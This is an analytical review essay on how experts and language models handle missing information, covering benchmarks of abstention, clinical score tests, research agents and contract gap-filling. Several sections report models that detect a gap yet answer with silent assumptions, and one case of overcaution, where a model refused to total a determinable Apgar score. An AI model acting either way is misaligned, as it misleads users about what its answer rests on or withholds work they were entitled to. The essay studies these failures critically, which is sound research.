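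The officers' stories leave out gaps they filled without noticing, because an officer who felt no doubt had no uncertain decision to write about. The study therefore can't show how often officers made assumptions without realizing it, and the basement fire and the Kosovo buses suggest that these assumptions may matter most. Officers may also have been reluctant to admit that they ignored a doubt or took a gamble, as Lipshitz and Strauss acknowledge.

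### Guessing a missing attribute

People often compare options when they know something about one that they don't know about another. Suppose two students apply for a place and only one has sent in her grades. The admissions officer can infer the missing grades from the rest of the file or count their absence against the applicant.

Inferences of this kind tend to be too extreme. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. When people have to guess her grade average, most immediately think of one that is as impressive as her early reading. But early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to the average. If both are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the correlation between them is $r$, the best linear prediction is

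$$z_{\text{grades}} = r \times z_{\text{reading}}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the correlation is 0.2, the mean grade is 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above the mean. Her predicted grade is then 3.0 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.16, whereas a prediction that matched her reading would be 3.8. Kahneman and Klein call the mistake of matching attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question (how impressive was her reading?) instead of the one they were asked.

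The evidence that people mark an option down for missing information is less direct here. Lipshitz and Strauss list a preference for options with clear probabilities as one known way of coping with uncertainty. They also looked at 25 decisions in which officers weighed pros and cons. In 20 of these, the officers chose one of the existing options, and in 15 of the 20, the chosen option had more advantages or fewer drawbacks than its rival. However, whenever an officer mentioned an uncertainty, Lipshitz and Strauss themselves counted it as a drawback. The result is therefore consistent with officers marking options down for missing information, but it can't establish that they did.

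Such a penalty makes sense if somebody had a reason to hide the information. If a seller doesn't mention a car's mileage, it is probably high. The penalty makes less sense if the information is missing by accident, as when the second applicant's school was slow to post her grades.

### When a gut feeling deserves trust

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decision making only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein give two. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are observable signs connected to what will happen. Second, the person must be able to learn those cues through enough practice and good feedback. The cues don't have to guarantee the outcome, since even a skilled poker player loses some hands.

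Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions for some judgements. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. When interviewed about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) also reports knowledge that was missing from nursing textbooks, about babies at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease.

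Intuition fails when either condition is missing. Long-range political forecasters have decades of experience, but the events they predict are too irregular to learn from, and experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers in a 15-year study. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between.

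Everyday decisions can have a milder version of this problem. A college that supports every student it expects to drop out will see many of them stay, but can't tell how many would have stayed anyway. A tester who skips a test may never hear about a fault the test would have found, unless a player reports it. Both could go for years without learning whether their default assumptions are right.

Skill in one task doesn't guarantee skill in a similar one. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and firefighters who know house fires well may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding. Even on a single task, the same expert can give different answers to the same case on different days.

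People can't reliably tell whether their gut feelings come from skill. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the predictions were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as confident about each new candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even if there is little of it. Practitioners may therefore feel more confident when they have less information, because there are fewer facts that could contradict each other.

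Experience can make people more confident. In another of Sieck and colleagues' scenarios, participants read contradictory evidence about whether an Afghan governor supported the United States. Those with field experience were initially 71% confident that they understood the situation, compared with 53% for laypeople, although they were also more likely to question the evidence against him.

### Is a model's answer a gut feeling?

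A language model also responds to cues by drawing on a very large number of earlier examples, and its default assumptions tend to be typical cases too. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the model's output a kind of intuition. The paper cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in his Nobel lecture that AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. It also compares models to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking, but stresses that this is a metaphor and not a claim that models have minds.

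The comparison fits Simon's definition well if "memory" can include what a model has learned in training. It explains why a model can answer an incomplete question fluently without any sign that something is missing, much as a firefighter can assume a floor plan based on a typical house fire.

But the comparison fits less well for the many current models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast intuition with slow reasoning that checks itself, and a written chain of reasoning gives a model an opportunity to test a first idea, as a commander does by imagining it carried out. They also say that intuitive systems fail in truly new situations, yet they mention AI's contributions to advancing mathematics, which are hard to explain if models can only handle the familiar. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka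 and Feufel, 2026) even bases prompts on Klein's theories, as a later section describes.

A more useful question is whether a model meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for a particular decision. For problems that many people have written about, it may have seen far more examples than any practitioner. But written examples are a poor substitute for experience when nobody has written down the valid cues, as was true of the nurses' cues before researchers interviewed them. A model that works from text also depends on someone to describe the scene. The officer in the burning house noticed the quiet himself, but someone typing a request for advice might not have mentioned it.

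In ordinary use, feedback is a bigger difference between practitioners and models. One commander ordered a crowd to move back from a burning building because he remembered a billboard falling off a roof at an earlier fire. A chatbot answering Natalie's question in a new session has no such memory of her company, and it won't get feedback on Monday about whether the test she skipped would have caught a fault. A company could change this by giving the model records of past decisions and their results, or by training it on them. Without such records, the model's default assumption reflects typical workplaces, which may differ from Natalie's.

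The model also doesn't bear the consequences of a mistake. The fighter pilots chose between assuming the worst and assuming the best partly by considering what a mistake would expose them to. A model can weigh consequences too, but it has to find them in the request or assume them, while a practitioner may know them from experience.

Natalie is a newcomer, so she also lacks most of these advantages. The testers who answered for her had general testing experience but no knowledge of this workplace. A tester who had worked on the game for years would probably have had a much stronger gut feeling about which test to skip, and better reason to trust it.

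## Whether models notice that information is missing

A model that makes a silent assumption may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Both produce the same confident answer, but they need different remedies, because a model that already notices gaps mainly needs to act on them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model won't ask for missing information if it can't tell what is missing.

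When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can measure separately whether it notices missing information and whether it then declines to answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested two such models on questions that lacked necessary information. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 model, mentioned the gap in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%, so in about 32% it noticed the gap and answered anyway. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned the gap and abstained slightly less often. A prompt that told the models to check for missing information first raised abstention to 65.8% for the Qwen3 model and 52.7% for the DeepSeek model. Training can raise it further, as a later section describes.

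A model's internal state may contain information that never appears in its written reasoning. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found a pattern inside 11 open models that separated impossible maths and coding problems from solvable ones before the models wrote anything. The models still often answered the impossible problems.

### Judging a question and answering it

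Another way to separate the steps is to give a model the same question twice, once to answer and once to assess. Su and Cardie did this in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) with 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Of these, 575 had several possible answers and 425 had one. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. Su and Cardie call all 575 ambiguous, but many only lack a detail, such as a year or a country.

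In one condition, the model simply received the question. In the other, it received a definition of ambiguity and had to say whether the question was ambiguous. The results for six of the ten models were:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led it to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
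| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

These are old models by the standards of December 2026. (Su and Cardie list the Claude models as version 3.5 in the main results but as 4.5 in one appendix table, so the age of those two is uncertain.)

The middle column makes the contrast between the first and last columns less striking. GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions, but it also labelled more than half of the clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. The prompt told the models that they were experts at analysing ambiguity, which may have led them to find it almost anywhere. The difference between the first two columns is therefore a better measure of recognition. For GPT-4.1 and Claude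 3.5 Sonnet it is about 24 percentage points, which is real but modest, and almost none of that recognition led to a question.

A low rate of clarifying questions isn't always bad. Someone who asks who played Annie may prefer a list of three actresses to being asked which film they mean. Su and Cardie sorted responses by whether they answered, refused or asked, so they counted an answer the same way even if it covered all three versions or named the assumed one. Their figures therefore can't show how many assumptions went unstated.

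Su and Cardie also repeated both tasks with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, much as a chatbot with web search would have. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. The models asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on roughly 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and roughly 0.3% with them.

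According to Su and Cardie, the passages act as a superficial cue that a question is answerable, so models stop looking for other readings. With the passages, GPT-4o called fewer of the ambiguous questions ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%). But it also wrongly called far fewer clear questions ambiguous (35.8%, down from 61.9%), so overall it told the two kinds apart better. The same is true of nine of the ten models. The passages may have helped partly because the original labels also relied on them. Still, the models became better at recognising ambiguity and less likely to ask about it, which is stronger evidence that recognising and asking are separate than if the passages had only acted as a superficial cue.

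### The range test

Whether missing information matters is much less open to dispute for scores that doctors calculate by adding up points than for general-knowledge questions. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 16 of these scores. One is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke or mini-stroke counts for 2 points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75 count for 1 point each. A total of 2 or more means the risk is high.

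If some items are unknown, a doctor can work out the lowest possible score, $S_{\min}$, by treating all of them as absent, and the highest, $S_{\max}$, by treating all of them as present. With a threshold $T$, there are three possible results:

- If $S_{\min} \geq T$, the patient meets the criterion.
- If $S_{\max} < T$, the patient does not.
- If $S_{\min} < T \leq S_{\max}$, nobody can tell without more information.

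The first two results are determinable in the sense used earlier. Three patients aged 65 show how this works for CHADS₂:

| What the doctor knows | Lowest score | Highest score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stroke; nothing about heart failure, blood pressure or diabetes | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Diabetes; no stroke or heart failure; blood pressure history unknown | 1 | 2 | Unable to determine |
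| No stroke, heart failure or diabetes; blood pressure history unknown | 0 | 1 | No |

The answer is clearest for the patient with the stroke, even though that patient has the most unknowns. Only one fact is missing about the patient with diabetes, but the answer depends on it. Watanabe and colleagues use nearly the same case as the stroke patient's and give its range as 3 to 5. A stroke alone gives 2 points, but the answer is the same either way.

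Two sensible default assumptions give opposite answers for that patient. High blood pressure is common in people with diabetes, so one could assume he has it and call the risk high. Or one could assume it would be in the notes if he had it, and call the risk low.

Because "Unable to determine" is one of the options, a lucky guess can't count as correct here. That can happen in tests that remove a fact but keep the original answer key. *RealFin* (2026), which removed necessary premises from finance questions, points out that a model's default assumption may happen to lead to the original answer, which then counts as correct even though the question doesn't support it.

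### Eight models and 94 cases

A doctor with ten years' experience wrote and checked the cases. Of these, 32 had complete information, 30 had gaps that made no difference, and 32 had gaps that did. The eight models first had to explain each score, and each model received cases only for the scores it had explained correctly (88% of them on average), so a model that failed a case did know the rules.

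Watanabe and colleagues used three prompts. The basic one asked only for a judgement, and another asked the model to think step by step first. A third added a dramatic warning about the harm a mistake would do, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if it was unsure. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Complete, basic prompt | Determinable, basic prompt | Undeterminable, basic prompt | Undeterminable, step by step | Undeterminable, with warning |
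|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 85 | 11 | 57 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 97 | 34 | 38 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 82 | 57 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 50 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 | 57 | 60 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 81 | 64 | 73 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 89 | 32 | 36 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 80 | 62 | 73 | 69 |

The newest of these models, GPT-5.2, is a year older than the strongest models of December 2026. With the basic prompt, it got only 3 of its 28 undeterminable cases right, although it could apply the rules when it had all the facts. Thinking step by step raised that to 16 of 28. Newer models weren't reliably better. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o, from 2024, beat four of the seven others on these cases and tied with a fifth, Claude Opus 4.5.

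Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention. Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones (a rank correlation of −0.45). In the clearest example, the warning raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on undeterminable cases from 64% to 86% but lowered it on determinable ones from 81% to 62%.

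The paper's figures don't support "inevitably". Compared with the basic prompt, the warning improved all eight models' results on undeterminable cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on determinable ones. Across the models, wrong answers fell from 126 to 82 on undeterminable cases and rose only from 24 to 29 on determinable ones. The correlation is also weaker evidence than its 24 points would suggest, because the points come from only eight models and so aren't independent. Counting Natalie's 30 runs as 30 respondents has the same problem.

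Asking a model to check its own answer didn't help much. In a new session, o3-pro looked at its answers to the 32 undeterminable cases and judged all of them correct, when only 11 were. (A later section looks at whether disagreement between repeated runs is a better warning sign.)

### What went wrong

With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave 125 wrong answers out of 666. (Watanabe and colleagues give the total as 333, but their counts for each model add up to 666.) In 102 of the 125, the model filled in a plausible value for missing information, usually by assuming that a finding was absent because the notes didn't mention it. In another 18, the model was too cautious and either answered that the score couldn't be calculated because an item was missing or chose the more serious category.

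GPT-5.2 was too cautious about a newborn's Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition from 0 to 10. The known items added up to 7, already in the normal range, and the missing item, muscle tone, could not lower the total. GPT-5.2 did not add up the known items and answered that it could not determine the result because one item was missing.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake with a man who had acute pancreatitis. The severity score has eight items, and three abnormal results make a case severe. His four known items were normal and four blood tests were missing, so his score could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini's output listed the missing tests and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for the case to be severe, but it classified the case as not severe on the grounds that the known results were reassuring.

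Gemini had clearly noticed the gap, and its conclusion isn't absurd as a bet. If each missing test had an independent 20% chance of being abnormal, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least three abnormal results would be 2.7%. At 50% each, it would be 31%, and very ill patients tend to have several abnormal results together. Whether a 3% risk is small enough to ignore depends on how harmful it would be to miss a severe case, as in the dropout example, and a doctor could order the tests. The answer was wrong under the score's rules, but a reader could see what Gemini had assumed. The 102 errors therefore include both silent assumptions and more open ones, so we can't tell from the count how often models failed to notice a gap.

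### How well people do

No doctors took the test, so the results show that the models fall well short of perfect accuracy, but not whether they do worse than doctors. Watanabe and colleagues put human accuracy at 100% in theory, because the rules determine every answer. But people make mistakes even when applying fixed rules, and Watanabe and colleagues describe premature conclusions as a recognised source of clinical error.

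In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested people, though not doctors. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. The participants read common-sense questions and school maths problems, some of which had a necessary number removed, and said whether each had a definite answer. They recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but they judged unanswerable maths problems less accurately than answerable ones.

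Open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) abstained less reliably than the participants, even though the models' prompt warned that information might be missing. However, the comparison favours the participants, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose a label, whereas the models had to refrain from answering. Su and Cardie's two tasks differ in much the same way.

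The models first mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but they then kept reasoning and often made up an answer. Versions of the same models without the extra reasoning training abstained more reliably, so training models to reach answers may have made them worse at abstaining.

People and models also seemed to fill the gaps differently. A participant asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name the prime minister of the country they lived in. The models were more likely to estimate a missing number, for example by assuming a common figure for the number of students on a campus. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at only a limited set of examples, but the pattern fits the previous section's distinction between a person's own situation and a typical one.

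### Research agents that answer a different question

A doctor's score has a fixed list of items to check, but most requests don't, and the person making them may not know what they have left out. The three junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study often omitted a limit on scope, a technical term or a preference. The team had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite questions from three public sets of research questions to remove the same kinds of detail, and two of the researchers checked the results. The rewritten questions were realistic enough that GPT-4o could tell similar ones from real users' first attempts only 54% to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing.

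When every removable detail was missing, the three agents responded as follows. Each range covers the three sets of questions.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |

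GPT-5.4 asked for missing information far more often than the two smaller agents, but mainly when a lot was missing. When only the limits on scope were missing, it asked in at most 1.7% of cases. A question that doesn't specify a time period or place still looks complete, which is the difficulty Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe. The agents may also have had little reason to ask. Their instructions didn't mention missing information, and the public version of DR Tulu can't take a follow-up message, so its users would have had to start again to answer a question.

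An AI judge then scored the reports against what the complete question asked for. When every removable detail was missing, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Some loss was unavoidable, because the judge marked the reports on details the agents never received. A librarian given the same vague request would also have gone wrong without asking for more detail, but the agents could have mentioned that information was missing.

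The quality of the models' citations did not reveal the problem, because it barely changed when the questions were shortened. With the complete questions, 70.9% of GPT-5.4's citations supported the claims they were attached to, compared with 68.8% with the shortened ones. For DR Tulu, the figures were 50.5% and 50.9%. Neither change was statistically significant.

One question was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader might check the references, find no errors, and still get advice meant for a different patient.

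The agents' searches suggest that the substitute details came from the models' training. When questions were shortened, a larger share of the words in the agents' search queries appeared nowhere in the user's question, their earlier searches or the documents they had found. The agents also found more new documents, but they didn't draw on them more when choosing what to search for next, so the extra searching didn't bring them back to what the user wanted.

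Newer agents can ask good questions when a gap stops them from working. In an October 2026 test by Huang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had to filter bank transactions without the necessary context. It asked which company's transactions to look for, where to save the result and what format to use. This single run was chosen as an example, so it shows that the model can notice such gaps but not how often it does.

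### Early diagnosis

Doctors start most diagnoses with missing information. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what they know so far, and use tests to narrow it down. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model worked through every case three times, going step by step from the differential diagnosis to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

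The models did worst at the start, on questions about differential diagnosis, which they failed in many cases more than 80% of the time. They failed questions about final diagnosis least often. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

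The scoring rule accounts for some of that 80%. The questions asked for every option that applied, and a model got full credit only if it chose all the correct options and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole question right only about 20% of the time ($0.85^{10}$), and so fail about 80% of such questions despite judging most options correctly. On the study's measure of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 was only 5 percentage points worse at differential diagnosis than at choosing tests.

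The rule also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. A model would fail if it settled on an answer too early, naming one condition and stopping, but also if it kept too many possibilities open, listing every correct condition and one extra. The failure rate therefore doesn't establish that the models overlooked what they didn't know.

Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which may have mattered a good deal, since GPT-5.2 did much better on the undeterminable cases when it worked step by step. They didn't test any doctors, who might have failed many of the same questions under such a strict rule. Separate counts of the conditions a model left out and those it wrongly added, with doctors scored the same way, would show whether models narrow the possibilities too soon.

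## Lawyers and models predicting a removed contract clause

Researchers can test whether practitioners or models fill gaps more accurately by deleting a clause from a signed contract, asking people and models what it provided, and checking their answers against the original. The two studies above couldn't make this comparison, because Natalie's problem had no correct answer and no doctors took the test of clinical scores. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) ran the contract test with lay readers, law students, lawyers and six models.

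Judges have to fill real gaps when something happens that a contract doesn't cover. In *Wood v. Lucy*, a 1917 New York case, Wood had the exclusive right to market Lady Duff-Gordon's wares for a share of the profits, but the contract contained no promise that he would make any effort. Judge Cardozo inferred one, partly from the exclusivity and the profit share. Many contract scholars assume that the remaining text is weak evidence about a missing term, so judges have to rely on legal defaults, trade customs or their own idea of good policy. Arbel and Hoffman wanted to measure how much the remaining text reveals.

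### The cancelled concert

One of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts was between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G, who was about to tour Europe for a fee of $40,000. They found it in PACER, a paid database of US court records, which made it less likely that it was in the models' training data. They changed the names and invented a dispute over whether the agency still gets its commission after the artist slips, falls and has to cancel a show.

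The clause they hid gives the agency its commission even if the show doesn't take place "for whatever reason", unless the agency's own gross negligence is to blame. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers, which appeared in random order:

- No, because without a show there is no fee to take a commission from.
- No, because a medical emergency cancels all payment obligations.
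- Yes, in full, because the agency successfully brokered the deal.
- Yes, but only in part, to account for the cancellation.

The third answer is correct, and two other passages in the contract support it. Section 6, which covers cancellation after an accident, includes the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." That rules out both "no" answers, but not the possibility that the agency gets only part of its commission. The visible part of the paragraph containing the hidden clause also describes the agency's job as done after its "successful brokerage" of an agreement, which is almost the wording of the correct answer. A patient reader could therefore answer correctly with little guesswork, though someone who skimmed the contract might assume that nobody earns a commission on a cancelled show.

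In the second case, an injured worker hires a law firm for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers. The share is 33.3% before the firm files a complaint in court and 40% afterwards. A day later, the worker accepts $60,000 from the employer without consulting the firm. The hidden clause still entitles the firm to its full fee of about $20,000.

In the third case, Milo's Tea Company has agreed to buy all its bottles of certain types from a manufacturer, CKS. Milo's writes that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, but Milo's then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets CKS charge for bottles it holds because of a purchase order or a forecast, for example once it has held them for more than three months.

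Anyone who chose the right answer then got a follow-up question about the details, such as what would cost the agency its commission.

### How the groups did

Arbel and Hoffman recruited 465 lay readers online, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, all older than the strongest models of December 2026. They ran each model 20 times, and every run covered the bottles case and one of the other two cases. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

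| Group | Concert and fee cases, average | Bottles case | All three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 52% | 61.6% | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | about 70% | 37.5% | 59% |
| Six models | about 97% | 70% | 88% |

The lawyers' and models' figures in the first column are calculated from the other two, assuming the three cases count equally. Law students did slightly better than lay readers overall. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right, and GLM 5.1 scored lowest, at 70%.

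Lay readers found the concert case hardest, with 32.2% correct, whereas the leading models scored above 90%. This difference may reflect patience as much as judgement. Arbel and Hoffman point out that models don't get tired or bored, and that the task was long and demanding for an online survey. Readers had to find one sentence in section 6, which a tired reader could easily miss.

The lawyers' overall lead over lay readers was not statistically significant. The evidence for their poor result in the bottles case is stronger, although it comes from a single contract. If all 48 lawyers answered that case, the 24-point difference from lay readers is more than three standard errors.

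The models' 120 runs can't be counted as 120 respondents, for the same reason that Natalie's 30 runs couldn't be counted as 30. They are also repeated answers about only three contracts, so the 88% doesn't show how well models predict contract terms in general.

### Knowledge of contracts or reading of this one

A model could do well without using the contract if it knew what such contracts usually provide. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman told the models that a user had left out the contract by mistake, gave them only its title and asked for their best inference. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%.

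Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about such deals and one-third to the particular contract. The scores fit this split, since the models beat the 25% expected from guessing by 63 points with the contract and by 43 points, or 68% as much, without it.

However, the average obscures how much the effect varied between cases. Withholding the contract made no significant difference to accuracy in the fee and bottles cases, but in the concert case accuracy fell almost to chance. The models' default assumptions were therefore enough in the first two cases but nearly useless in the concert case, where the contract text almost stated the answer.

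In another check, Arbel and Hoffman used a model to help rewrite each contract to favour the other side. They kept the questions and answers the same, and accuracy fell to 60%. It isn't clear what this figure measures. In *Contract MadLibs*, a blog post about the study, Hoffman explains that when the document changed, the models changed their predictions to incorrect ones. This implies that predictions were scored against the original clause. If so, the 60% consists of answers that stayed the same even though the rest of the contract now favoured the other side, and a more attentive reader would have scored lower. But Arbel and Hoffman also treat the 60% as an estimate of models' accuracy on unusual deals, which would make sense only if the correct answers had changed with the contracts. On either reading, the fall in accuracy shows that the models used the text.

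The description of a dispute can also reveal the answer. Arbel and Hoffman collected newly filed contracts from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company documents, hid a clause in each and asked models which side should win. In a preliminary set of 60, the models got 76% right from the description of the dispute alone and 82% with the contract. Random guessing would get 50%.

Arbel and Hoffman then looked at the hard disputes in a set of 145 contracts that three models had been tested on. A dispute counted as hard for one model if the other two mostly got it wrong without the contract. On these disputes, adding the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. They take this as evidence that models do more than exploit clues in the questions, and the contract text did change many answers. But 49% on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing. With the contract, the models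 often avoided the wrong default assumption but did not reliably reach the right answer.

### Standard clauses and unusual ones

Arbel and Hoffman's largest test of the four-option format used 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026. Each of the six models answered once per contract, and 87% of the answers were correct. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.1% and 88.4% on the 112 contracts filed after their training data ended in August 2025, so memorisation can't explain those scores.

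Accuracy depended heavily on how standardised the document was:

| Type of contract or provision | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes (written promises to repay a debt) | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights (an investor's right to have shares registered for public sale) | 67% |
| Indemnification (who covers whose losses) | 61% |

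A model also sorted the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual legal or market default. The six models were right 93.6% of the time on clauses that followed the default and 59.8% of the time on clauses that went against it. If every clause fell into one of these groups, the overall accuracy implies that only about 22 of the 119 went against the default. Those 22 would account for more than half of all the errors.

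This comparison is partly circular, because models are likely to fail to predict a clause that another model classifies as unusual. Arbel and Hoffman call the classification suggestive, since experts might also disagree about it. The differences between types of contract show the same pattern and don't depend on the classification.

The 59.8% is also the best evidence that the models weren't just choosing standard terms. A model that always chose the usual term would get almost every unusual clause wrong, and one that guessed at random would get a quarter right. Something in the contract or the question evidently led the models away from the default in most of these cases.

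The overall 87% is still a poor guide to how a model would do in court. Arbel and Hoffman note that people tend to settle disputes with predictable outcomes, so unusual terms may be more common in the disputes that reach a judge. If half the gaps in litigation were unusual, the same two rates would give an accuracy of about 77%.

### Drawn to the usual term

In the bottles case, most of the lawyers who answered incorrectly thought Milo's had to pay only for signed purchase orders. Hoffman reports that their comments showed they had considered the question and believed this was the industry default. Experience had taught them to recognise a familiar type of deal, as it teaches firefighters to recognise familiar situations, but this deal was different from the type they knew.

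Models didn't make the same mistake on that question. Seventy per cent of their runs gave the correct answer, and they did just as well without the contract, so their default assumption about bottle supply seems to have differed from the lawyers'. It may simply have been luckier. (The answer key is also debatable. Under the clause, a forecast isn't enough unless CKS has also held the bottles for more than three months or another condition applies. One of the answers that Arbel and Hoffman marked wrong was that Milo's must pay because CKS had held the bottles for a long time. They admit that it is tempting, but they prefer the answer about the forecast because the forecast was the reason CKS made the bottles.)

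The follow-up question asked what price CKS could charge. The hidden clause let CKS choose between the current market price, $8,950, and the cost of raw materials plus storage, $6,400. None of the 84 runs that got the first question right got this one right. In 81, the model answered that CKS could charge only the contract price of $8,516, and in the other three it answered that CKS could choose between the contract price and the market price. Human participants did much better. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the prices listed in section 1 of the contract attracted the models. The contract price is also what a buyer normally pays, so the models could have reached the same wrong answer from general knowledge.

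This question strongly affected the stricter score, which required both answers to be right. The models got both right 54% of the time across the three cases, compared with about 26% for people and 6.25% for guessing. The models scored zero in the bottles case, so they must have averaged about 81% in the other two.

The models made many of the same mistakes on the 119 contracts too. All six were right on 87 and wrong on the same five. Each of the five hidden clauses seemed to reverse a default. One let a licence holder pass its rights to any third party without the owner's consent.

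Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why all six models missed the same five clauses. If each model had an independent 40% chance of missing each of the 22 or so unusual clauses, the chance that all six would miss a given one would be $0.4^6$, or 0.4%. The expected number of shared misses would then be about 0.09, and five would be very unlikely. The models also tended to choose the same wrong answer. All six agreed on two of the five contracts, and they split four to two or five to one on the other three.

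The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54. The formula given earlier for averaging two models extends to $n$ models as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

so six models with a correlation of 0.54 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. The formula describes averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes on a contract, but asking five more models clearly buys much less than five more opinions.

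The models' agreement is still informative. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them (98%). But a user can't tell from the agreement alone whether a contract is one of the exceptions, where somebody negotiated a different term.

### Clauses that nobody wrote

These tests remove clauses that someone wrote, but a real gap may exist because no one ever wrote a clause. Hoffman concedes that a term the parties wrote may leave traces elsewhere in the document that an unwritten one would not. This is a serious problem in the concert contract, where section 6 refers directly to the commission that the hidden clause protects.

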